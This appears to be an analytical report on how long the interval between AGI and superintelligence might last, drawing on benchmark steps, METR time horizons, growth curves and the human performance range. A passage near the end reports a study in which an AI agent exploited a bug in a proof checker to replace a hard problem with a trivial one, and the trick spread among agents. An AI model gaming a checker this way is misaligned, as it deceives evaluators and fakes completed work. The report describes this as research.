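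OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports the newest GDPval result: GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal version with longer and more complex projects. That gain alone doesn't show whether either model is at, above or below the level of professionals, because it could be a rise from 40% to 46.2% or from 60% to 66.2%.

### Releases that jump past a level

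So far, this report has mostly described AI as improving along a smooth curve. In practice, companies release new models at intervals, so the best publicly available AI improves in steps. If a release takes capability from below L to above it, both wordings are satisfied on the same day. The wordings give different dates only if a release's capability is exactly L.

The steps are also large enough to skip over small margins. The research organisation Epoch AI compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives a sense of the size of real steps. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as a single score based on nearly 40 benchmarks. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the improvement between those two models.

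Epoch AI initially estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 before. Using data up to 1 September 2026, it puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

The data behind that analysis list 13 reasoning models that held the top score in turn, from o1-mini at 136.6 points in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026. The top score rose 12 times in 635 days, or about once every seven and a half weeks. The increases averaged 2.2 points and ranged from 0.3 to 6.0.

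Suppose that in 2025 someone had set AGI at 152 points and a "slightly superhuman" milestone at 153. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 that October. The next leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 153.1 on 18 November and would have passed both milestones at once. If the milestones had instead been 150.2 and 150.4, GPT-5 Pro would have passed only the lower one, and Gemini 3 Pro would have passed the higher one 42 days later. The milestones that were closer together would have been passed further apart in time, purely because of where the models' scores happened to fall.

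The table is based on moving a pair of thresholds along the range from 136.6 to 162.5 points. It gives the share of positions at which a single release would have passed both thresholds, and the time that a smooth rise of 14 points a year would take to get from one to the other.

| Distance between thresholds | One release passes both | Time on a smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 62% of positions | 26 days |
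| 2 points | 30% | 52 days |
| 3 points | 14% | 78 days |
| 36 points | Never, since the largest step was 6 points | About 2.6 years |

The last row is roughly the distance from GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023, to Claude Fable 5. AI took more than three years to cover it, partly because progress was slower before the reasoning models. If superintelligence were as far above AGI as Claude Fable 5 is above GPT-4, companies could not reach both milestones at nearly the same time with steps of the size they have been making. They would need a far larger step or a much faster series of releases.

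The index can't be used to determine, to within a point, when a model has passed a threshold, because its error bars are wider than most steps. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The model it overtook, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7, well inside that interval. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that the organisation changed its statistical method in November 2026, partly to compare models directly.

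The ECI does not mark the human level either. Later that month, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two then at the top of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Anyone who wants to put AGI on this scale has to choose a score for it, and the table shows only how long it would take to get a given distance above that score at the recent rate.

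### Contracts, forecasting questions and "far above"

The difference between "at least" and "more than" matters to people who have to decide whether something happened. It matters little for the $100 billion definition of AGI in OpenAI's reported contract, because a company that earns $100 billion a year takes in another dollar every 0.0003 seconds and would meet both versions at practically the same moment. It matters more in a contract under which a hospital pays once an AI "matches or beats" its radiologists on half of all scans. With ties like those in the example above, dropping "matches or" could delay the payment by more than a year.

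Forecasting questions can go wrong in the same way, particularly when the scale is coarse. On a ten-question test, an AI needs nine right answers to score at least 90% and all ten to score above 90%, whereas on a thousand-question test it needs 900 and 901. If people already get 100% on a test, AI can't score above the human level, however good it becomes, so the answer to a forecasting question about whether it will has to be no. The writer of a forecasting question can avoid most of these disputes by stating the human score, the tolerance and how ties are treated.

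"Far above" needs its own numerical threshold, because rules about ties or tolerances can't determine how far is enough. An AI that beats the best individual expert by one point is "above" that expert, but it has barely narrowed the gap between the expert and the large organisations that Genewein and colleagues use for comparison.

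## How long the interval lasts under exponential growth

If AI grows at a steady exponential rate, anyone who puts a number on "far above" can calculate how long the interval lasts. Steady means that capability multiplies by the same factor every year and that AGI does not speed this up.

### The formula

Let A be the capability of the first AGI and S the capability of the first superintelligence, and let R be the ratio S ÷ A. If capability grows at a continuous rate g, then t years after AGI it is

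C(t) = A × e^(gt)

Superintelligence arrives when C(t) equals S. At that moment e^(gt) = R, so

interval = ln(R) ÷ g

The same result is easier to use in doublings. The doubling time is ln(2) ÷ g, and the number of doublings between the two levels is log₂(R), so

interval = number of doublings × doubling time

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which is ten months if the doubling time is a month and ten years if it is a year. Exponential growth does not by itself make the interval short. Savings at 3% interest also grow exponentially, but they would take more than 470 years to grow from £167 to £200 million.

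Under exponential growth, multiplying AI's capability by a given factor always takes the same time, but adding a given amount takes less time as capability rises. Growing from 1 unit to 101 takes 6.7 doublings, for example, while growing from 1,000 units to 1,100 takes only 0.14. The belief that exponential growth brings AGI and superintelligence close together in time may come from picturing the gap in capability as a fixed amount. Someone who thinks exponential growth alone makes the gap negligible therefore has to believe that superintelligence is a small step up compared with what an AGI can already do.

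### From a month's work to a research field

The time horizon of an AI model is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Suppose AGI means an AI that reliably completes tasks that would take a skilled person a month, or 167 working hours. For superintelligence, take the low end of Genewein and colleagues' standard, 10,000 experts working for ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is

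10,000 × 10 × 2,000 = 200 million hours

The ratio of 200 million to 167 is about 1.2 million, and log₂ of 1.2 million is about 20.2. An AI would therefore have to double its time horizon about 20 times to get from this AGI to this superintelligence.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon measure and found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the doubling time may have been four months in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Twenty doublings take about 5 years at 89 days each, 7 years at four months each and 12 years at seven months each. Even 5 years is well within Bostrom's "moderate" class and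 too long to describe as "almost at once".

The example has a serious weakness, which is that a team's total hours are not one long task. Ten thousand people work side by side, and each of them puts in only 20,000 hours over the decade. If copies of an AI could divide the work as the experts do, each copy would need a time horizon of 20,000 hours at most. That is 6.9 doublings above a month, which shortens the interval considerably:

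| Longest task the superintelligence must do | Doublings from one month | At 89 days | At four months | At seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's work for a year | 3.6 | 10 months | 14 months | 2.1 years |
| One person's work for ten years | 6.9 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |
| 10,000 people's work for ten years | 20.2 | 4.9 years | 6.7 years | 11.8 years |

The middle row assumes that the copies cooperate well, and METR's tests provide no evidence about that. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. None of the tasks involve interacting with other agents, and METR thinks that having to coordinate or compete would probably make them harder. An AI that could do ten years of one person's work might still be bad at running a laboratory. The bottom row could be too low for the same reason, but it could also be far too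 high, because much of what 10,000 people do in ten years consists of tasks that take a day.

The table also shows that uncertainty about the doubling time matters more than uncertainty about the standard for superintelligence. Raising the standard tenfold, from 10,000 experts to 100,000, adds 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the middle rate. Replacing the fastest doubling time with the slowest adds almost seven years.

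### How METR measures time horizons

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's procedure. The current version, which the paper reanalyses, has 228 tasks related to software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR had software engineers attempt the tasks, usually with about four attempts per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, it used an expert's estimate. It then ran each AI on the tasks several times and recorded how often the AI succeeded, regardless of how long it took.

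The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results. If p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, METR assumes that

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where α reflects how capable the model is and β how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is the t for which log₂(t) = α ÷ β. If α is 8 and β is 1, the 50% horizon is 2⁸ minutes, or a little over four hours. The 80% horizon is where the left side equals ln(4), or about 1.39, which gives 98 minutes.

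Most people wouldn't call a model reliable if it fails half the time, and requiring a higher success rate can shorten the horizon drastically. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The difference is 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months at a doubling time of four months. If the two horizons grow at the same rate, though, requiring 80% delays both AGI and superintelligence by 14 months, so the interval between them doesn't change.

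To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it has been running out of them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the four-month rate. Anthropic's next record holder, Claude Mythos Preview, reached roughly 16 hours, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above that length were unreliable with the tasks it had.

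Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At that rate, 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. Nobody could run such timings for a task that takes 10,000 people a decade. METR's original set ran from one second to 16 hours, which is about 16 doublings. The superintelligence in the example is almost 24 doublings above the top of that range, so the estimate extends the trend far beyond what anyone has observed.

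METR updated its time horizon chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

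### Which doubling time applies

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. Whether AI progress sped up this much in 2024 is disputed.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that part of the speed-up may come from how METR built its test. The short tasks are single steps, while most of the long ones resemble chains of steps. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a chain of 100 steps about 37% of the time; at 99.5%, it will complete the chain about 61% of the time. A small gain on short tasks therefore becomes a large gain on long ones, so measured progress would speed up around the time models moved from short tasks to long ones, even if underlying progress was steady. Lewis offers this only as a possible explanation.

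Others accept the faster rate but doubt that it will last or that it applies to everything. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, and that this growth must slow once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of their spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and cautioned that it may not extend to other work. Superintelligence has to surpass people at virtually everything, so the abilities that improve most slowly would determine when it arrives.

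AI companies' own research gives some idea of the trend outside tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's AI agents rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two figures, with the tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's, although the horizon itself is far below 16 hours.

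At 80%, the same curves show the horizon rising only from about 13 minutes to 16 over the seven months. Two points are little evidence for a curve, and 80% lies well outside their range. Still, the result is consistent with Ramez Naam's finding in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in OpenAI's data, the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart predict. If reliable performance does improve more slowly than performance at 50%, the interval between a reliable AGI and a reliable superintelligence would be longer than the table suggests.

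### Why "exponential" needs a unit

Suppose the time horizon of AI models doubles every four months, from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The base-2 logarithms of these numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. They rank the models in the same order, but they grow linearly rather than exponentially. So "AI is improving exponentially" is incomplete unless the speaker says which measure is growing exponentially.

Lewis argues that no existing measure settles which picture is right. Measuring how fast AI is improving would require an interval scale, on which each unit means the same gain in capability, just as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Saying that an AI is "twice as capable" would also require a true zero. Test scores have equal units and a true zero as scores, but not as measures of ability. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably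 better at maths, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better.

Treating time horizons as a literal measure of capability leads to odd results. *General capability* gives 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. By that measure, one update improved AI by 426 minutes, more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this hard to believe and proposes that the exponential may instead come from people, because the time a person needs rises exponentially as tasks get harder. Someone who can recall a multiplication table in seconds might need weeks with textbooks to answer one doctoral exam question. If so, a steady gain in ability would appear as exponential growth in time horizons. He concedes that one could also treat time horizons as the real measure and accept the odd results.

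Progress looks linear when measured by the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Lewis finds that every six percentage points correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 20 doublings would require about 120 points, but the maximum score is 100. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling, and the best models' scores on it have also risen in a nearly straight line.

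Even within METR's own data, some doublings are harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI from which models solved it, then compared that with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason in advance why longer tasks should follow the same pattern. If difficulty levels off again somewhere above one month, a single release could bring several doublings, but if it rises steeply, each doubling could take years.

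The choice of scale does not change the interval itself. If AGI arrives in March 2030 and superintelligence in March 2035, the interval is five years on every scale that keeps the systems in the same order. The forecast does depend on the scale, because a forecaster has to assume that some particular quantity will keep growing steadily. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that this leaves a lot of freedom, since progress will always look like a straight line on some measure after the fact. Forecasters can guard against this by naming the measure beforehand.

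### Effective compute and two possible intervals

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. It has a clearer unit than capability does, because one can count a computer's operations and then ask how many an older algorithm would have needed for the same result. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. Computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold:

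1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year, which means doubling about every 110 days. All three figures are uncertain. They also mention an estimate of sixfold for algorithms, which would make the total 22.5-fold. If spending on hardware stopped growing, they think the cost of running a given AI workload would still fall at least fourfold a year.

But effective compute is an input to AI, and the length of the interval depends on how fast capabilities grow. Genewein and colleagues describe two cases. If capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute, they grow exponentially. If each further gain requires a multiple of the previous compute, capabilities grow only with the logarithm of compute, so exponential growth in compute produces linear progress. Actual growth could also fall anywhere between these two cases.

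The interval differs greatly between these cases. Suppose effective compute has grown tenfold a year for the past ten years and continues to do so. Suppose also that AGI arrived today, and that superintelligence requires AI to gain as much capability again as it gained over those ten years. In the logarithmic case, AI gains one unit of capability for every tenfold increase in compute, so it gained ten units in the past decade and will take another decade to gain ten more. In the proportional case, capability rose from 1 unit to 10 billion, and the same gain again would bring it to about 20 billion, which takes only 110 days because it is a single doubling.

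Changing the definition of superintelligence also affects the two cases differently. In the proportional case, raising the capability required for superintelligence tenfold adds one year. In the logarithmic case, the interval doubles if superintelligence is placed twice as far above AGI, so forecasters need to choose that distance much more carefully. Slower growth lengthens the interval in both cases. For the ratio of 1.2 million in the earlier example, the proportional case gives about 6 years at tenfold growth and 10 years at fourfold.

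Time horizons do not fit either case consistently. *METR Time Horizons* puts their growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. If effective compute grew tenfold a year throughout, horizons grew roughly with its square root at first and later in direct proportion to it. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that scores on many tests had recently been rising faster and reaching their maximum. They take this as a sign that capabilities have recently grown faster than linearly, but do not think anyone can say definitively which trend will hold.

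### How the shape of the curve changes the interval

Growth can also speed up or slow down along the way. With hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. A simple version is

C(t) = A ÷ (1 − gt)

which reaches infinity when t = 1 ÷ g. Solomonoff's "speed explosion" has this shape. With S-shaped growth, capability rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off below a ceiling.

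The table compares four curves that have the same growth rate at the AGI level. At that rate, the exponential curve doubles every four months. The S-shaped curve levels off at 10,000 times the AGI level.

| Shape | Time to 2 times AGI | Time to 1,000 times AGI | Time to 1 million times AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.8 months | 480 years | 480,000 years |
| Exponential | 4 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
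| Hyperbolic | 2.9 months | 5.8 months | 5.8 months |
| S-shaped | 4 months | 3.4 years | Never |

The hyperbolic curve is the only one of the four on which the definition of superintelligence hardly affects the interval. It reaches a thousand times the AGI level in nearly six months and a million times about four hours later. Someone who expects this kind of growth can reasonably say it doesn't matter whether superintelligence means a small research team or the whole of humanity.

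The curve has no jump in it, but progress can look like a jump to people who don't watch AI continuously. Suppose a laboratory tested this AI once a month. After five months it would be about 7.5 times as capable as the first AGI, which might seem fast but manageable. The formula would then pass every finite level before the sixth test, so the laboratory would record nothing in between. Secrecy can also make slower progress look sudden. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its developers may have seen it improve gradually, but the public saw a sudden leap when it beat the champion Lee Sedol.

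No real quantity becomes infinite, so hyperbolic growth has to end somewhere. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and expect that limits of some kind would normally slow it long before the formula reached infinity, turning the curve into an S. How much this changes the table depends on the level at which growth stops. A ceiling at a billion times the AGI level would leave almost the whole hyperbolic row intact, while one at 500 times would rule out the superintelligence in the last two columns.

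A ceiling is also hard to detect while capability is still well below it. In the table, the S-shaped curve reaches 1,000 times the AGI level less than three weeks after the exponential one, even though by then it is a tenth of the way to its ceiling. Measurement errors as large as those in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would completely hide that difference.

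## How wide the human range is, and whether progress stops there

The human range is the span of performance from the weakest to the best human on a task. An AI at the level of the median person has to cross the upper half of this range before it can outperform everyone. Some writers expect AI to cross the whole range almost at once because they think it is very narrow. Others suspect that AI will slow down or stop there because it learns so much from people.

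### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a narrow human range in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He argues that people picture intelligence as running from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal only with other people in everyday life. He draws a much longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum, and perhaps a few minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both of theirs. Yudkowsky therefore calls the distance between the two men "tiny, in the space of brain designs".

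Scott Alexander applied this idea to forecasts in his Slate Star Codex blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If AI reached a mouse's level in 2020 and a chimpanzee's in 2030, it might reach an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January.

Yudkowsky's line also extends far to the right of Einstein. As evidence of how much room there is, he notes that people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers, and that the human brain evolved for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, not for physics. He admits that his picture of the far end, with brains the size of planets, comes from science fiction. But if there is that much room, a superintelligence could be very far beyond any AGI. The essay supports the idea that AI would progress quickly from the level of an average person to that of the best, but it gives no reason to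 think that the remaining distance is short.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". They may have had different scales in mind. A commenter on the essay, bob unwin9, observes that Einstein and the village idiot both learned their native language without lessons, and both understand what other people want and how solid objects behave. They are nearly level on those abilities but very far apart on slow, deliberate reasoning, such as working out a theory of gravity.

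### Broken copies of a good design

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepts that human brains are very similar but denies that this makes a genius about as easy to build as an idiot. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic can fix in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already in the car. A home-made car that reaches two miles an hour contains none of that work, so its builder can't conclude that it will soon match the fastest rocket cars. Grace suggests that catching up could take two centuries.

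The brain of a dead person can also closely resemble that of a living one. Grace notes that AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, and that this didn't mean it was about to pass living humans.

Grace attributes the differences between people to evolution, which would produce them however hard intelligence is to design. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection gradually removes them. If many of these mutations affect the brain, the balance between the two processes determines how much people vary. An engineer therefore can't learn much from that variation, because it would exist whether the next improvement to the brain was easy or nearly impossible. Grace allows an exception if the harm a typical mutation does happens to match the difficulty of making a brain slightly better.

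AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares what people achieve instead of how their brains are built. It cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones. Runners' bodies are built almost identically, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. AI Impacts concedes that differences at work may come from training or motivation as much as from general ability. It thinks the human range is wide, but that nobody can infer much from this about the pace of AI.

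Alexander found Grace's mutation explanation plausible but incomplete. It accounts for why people differ, but not for why the gap between an average person and Einstein would be anywhere near as large as the gap between a mouse and an average person. He considered several other explanations.

One explanation Alexander considered is that the brain evolved for tasks like swinging through trees and has to play chess in a roundabout way. He compared it to a child whose powerful computer runs only Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The best players would be those who can use more of the underlying machine for chess. This explanation fits chess but not driving, which uses abilities that brains did evolve for, such as recognising objects and steering around them. When Alexander wrote, self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst human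 drivers and the best. He also considered that an AI might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, but he was surprised that the average would fall within the human range so often.

The explanation he found most convincing is that the human range is enormous. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some scale of animal intelligence, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is far cleverer than a chimpanzee, but most of the scale lies between him and Einstein. An AI that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score would need another 45 years at the same pace to reach Einstein's.

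Alexander worried that if evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to Einstein in a relatively short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. A hydrogen bomb is similarly hard to invent but easy to enlarge. In that case, a wide human range would take AI longer to cross only if AI kept improving at its old pace.

### How long AI has taken to cross the range

Because the arguments from brains are largely inconclusive, AI Impacts looked at tasks where machines had already overtaken people. For each task, it chose scores to represent a weak human and the best human, then calculated the number of years between a machine first passing the lower score and one first passing the higher.

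| Task | Machine passes a weak human | Machine passes the best human | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to better than the best human. It uses Elo ratings, a points system that ranks players by their results against each other. A beginner has about 800 points, and the highest human rating on record was 2,882. The roboticist Hans Moravec put a 1957 program at about 800, though he gave no source, and a program called Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a player has the higher rating. Using that match as the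 end point would give 40 years.

In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) relies on informed guesses about early programs. They had no ratings because they did not play in tournaments. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017. That October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of a long series against Ke Jie, the new one would have beaten him more than half the time, so 2017 is a reasonable date for AI passing the best human player even if AlphaGo was lucky in May.

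AI crossed the human range much faster in image classification. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes a test in which a person or program has five guesses at what a picture shows. Five AI Impacts staff and friends took the test, and their median error rate was 19%. The program AlexNet reached 15.3% in 2012. The best human error rate was 5.1%, from an annotator who had practised on hundreds of images, and a program reached 4.5% in 2015.

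The start date depends heavily on those five people. Their scores ranged from 74% to 89%, and AlexNet would not have passed the best of them. If that person had been the weak human, the crossing would have started later and taken less than three years. The end date is also uncertain, because hardly anyone labels pictures competitively and a really dedicated person might get below a 5.1% error rate.

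A commenter on Slate Star Codex raised the more general problem that people only arrange contests between humans and computers when both have a chance of winning, so nobody holds one for compiling spreadsheets. Tasks on which machines went from useless to unbeatable in a single step may have left no history to study, so slow crossings of the human range could be over-represented. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples are board games and that it has not looked into arithmetic.

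### Whether beginners belong in the range

A chess player rated 800 has usually just learned the rules. Yudkowsky's argument was about brains, and a beginner's brain may be as good as a grandmaster's, so a fairer test would compare people who had trained equally hard.

Chess programs gained an average of about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006. AI Impacts quotes a rule of thumb that professional level starts at 2,200. At that rate, programs would have spent about 33 of the 49 years below professional level and 16 above it. Counting only the professional range therefore shortens the time they took to cross the human range by about two thirds, but that is still far longer than Alexander's one night.

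For Go the effect could be larger. One participant in an online discussion guessed that if everyone trained extensively, only about ten handicap stones would separate an unusually bad player from the best one. The same person guessed that each stone was worth roughly a doubling in the size of the neural network. Ten doublings would make the network about 1,000 times larger. If the computing needed grew in proportion, and effective compute rose tenfold a year, AI would cross that range in three years instead of more than thirty. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much of the historical record may consist of machines catching up with people who had never studied the game.

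Which group of people AGI should be compared with depends on how AGI is defined. Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI is already in the middle of the trained range, while Genewein and colleagues start from the median person. On specialised work that few people have trained for, an AGI at the median person's level could start near the bottom of the trained range and still have to go through the slow period of improvement seen in chess.

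### Did language models refute the argument?

In 2025 someone wrote on the social network X that the chart with the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between them, partly out of youthful idealism. But he said he had won the one clear bet that his peers had made against him on the question, and that AI had crossed the range in less than 7% of its 75-year history. By his account, the crossing arguably began as late as 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1.

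Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed the admission. He had long considered the chart the clearest case of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong about AI. Another participant objected that the essay was about how much intelligence is possible in principle, and that language models had provided no evidence on that. Shlegeris then took his remark back and said he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky replied that this was unnecessary, because he himself had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

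Seven percent of 75 years is a little over five years. That is short compared with the history of AI but longer than a US presidential term, and someone who wants to know how long the interval will last needs the number of years, not the share. The crossing also takes up a much larger share of AI's history when measured by computing instead of time. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, the most recent five years account for about 99.9% of all the computing that has ever gone into such runs.

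Other people in the discussion thought that language models could not test the argument, because they learn by imitation. The internet is full of text by ordinary people, but it is much harder to collect enough text by brilliant ones. A model would therefore reach an average level quickly and improve slowly afterwards, even if the difference between an average brain and a brilliant one were tiny. One reply was that, if this were happening, METR's time horizons should have started to grow more slowly, but they have grown faster since 2024.

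### What could hold AI at the human level

Shortages of money, chips or electricity could slow AI down at any level, so a pause specifically at the human level would need a cause that involves humans. Genewein and colleagues discuss several possible causes, but think AI is unlikely overall to stop near human intelligence, at least if large groups of AIs count.

The most familiar possible limit on progress is data. Language models start by learning to predict text that people wrote, and the models are growing faster than the supply of new text. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply could run out within this decade. Training a model on its own output is not a simple fix, because in some experiments doing this naively made performance level off and even get worse.

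A system can learn from its own work, however, if it has a way to make that work better than its usual standard. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, does this in a loop:

1. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search uses these suggestions to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen at a glance.
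3. The network trains to predict what the search found.
4. The improved network guides the next search.

AlphaZero's training loop contains no human games, so human skill doesn't limit it, and AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. Genewein and colleagues think something similar could work for language models. A model would use a lot of computing power to improve its answers, and the next model would learn from the improved versions.

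Chess programs also show no sign of having slowed down as they passed the best human players. They gained about 43 Elo points a year while they crossed the human range. From 2006 to July 2020, when they were already better than every human, the top rating rose from 2,902 to 3,558, or about 47 points a year. The difference between the two rates means little, because it is small and the early ratings are poor. By the time programs passed the best players, some of those players had begun to learn from them.

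A deeper worry is what Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, calls the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from human writing, so they absorb concepts people have already formed. They may be very good at combining those concepts without being able to form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as a modern one, all of it written before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. On this view, models have passed human tests so quickly because the tests cover knowledge that humans had already organised.

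The example shows less than it seems to, because no single person who knew only what people knew in 1650 would have arrived at general relativity either. It took thousands of people more than two centuries. A fair comparison would give the AI as many copies as there were people, as much time, and the chance to do experiments. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a better test, which was to give an AI only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and see if it came up with general relativity. He said that AI at that point clearly could not. But most physicists of the early 1900s couldn't have done it either, so an AI could fail the test and still be well above the median physicist.

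Even if the barrier exists, it might slow progress more than it limits how far progress can go. New concepts about the physical world require experiments, and chemical reactions and biological processes take the same time however fast an AI thinks. Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI might then improve at the pace of laboratory science. They add that if the barrier held each AI at the human level, millions of copies working together might still far exceed that level.

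The last candidate is the difficulty of judging work that is better than anything people can do. Training an AI requires telling good results from bad ones quickly and many times over. Experts may be unable to mark answers above the human level, and an automatic marker can have faults that the AI learns to exploit, so that its scores keep rising even though its ability may not. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, though some agents denounced it, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott.

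Chess avoids the problem because two programs can play each other and the rules determine who won. Most professional work has no such rules. Genewein and colleagues suggest contests between AI systems as one way to measure superhuman AI, but nobody has yet designed one that tests general intelligence.

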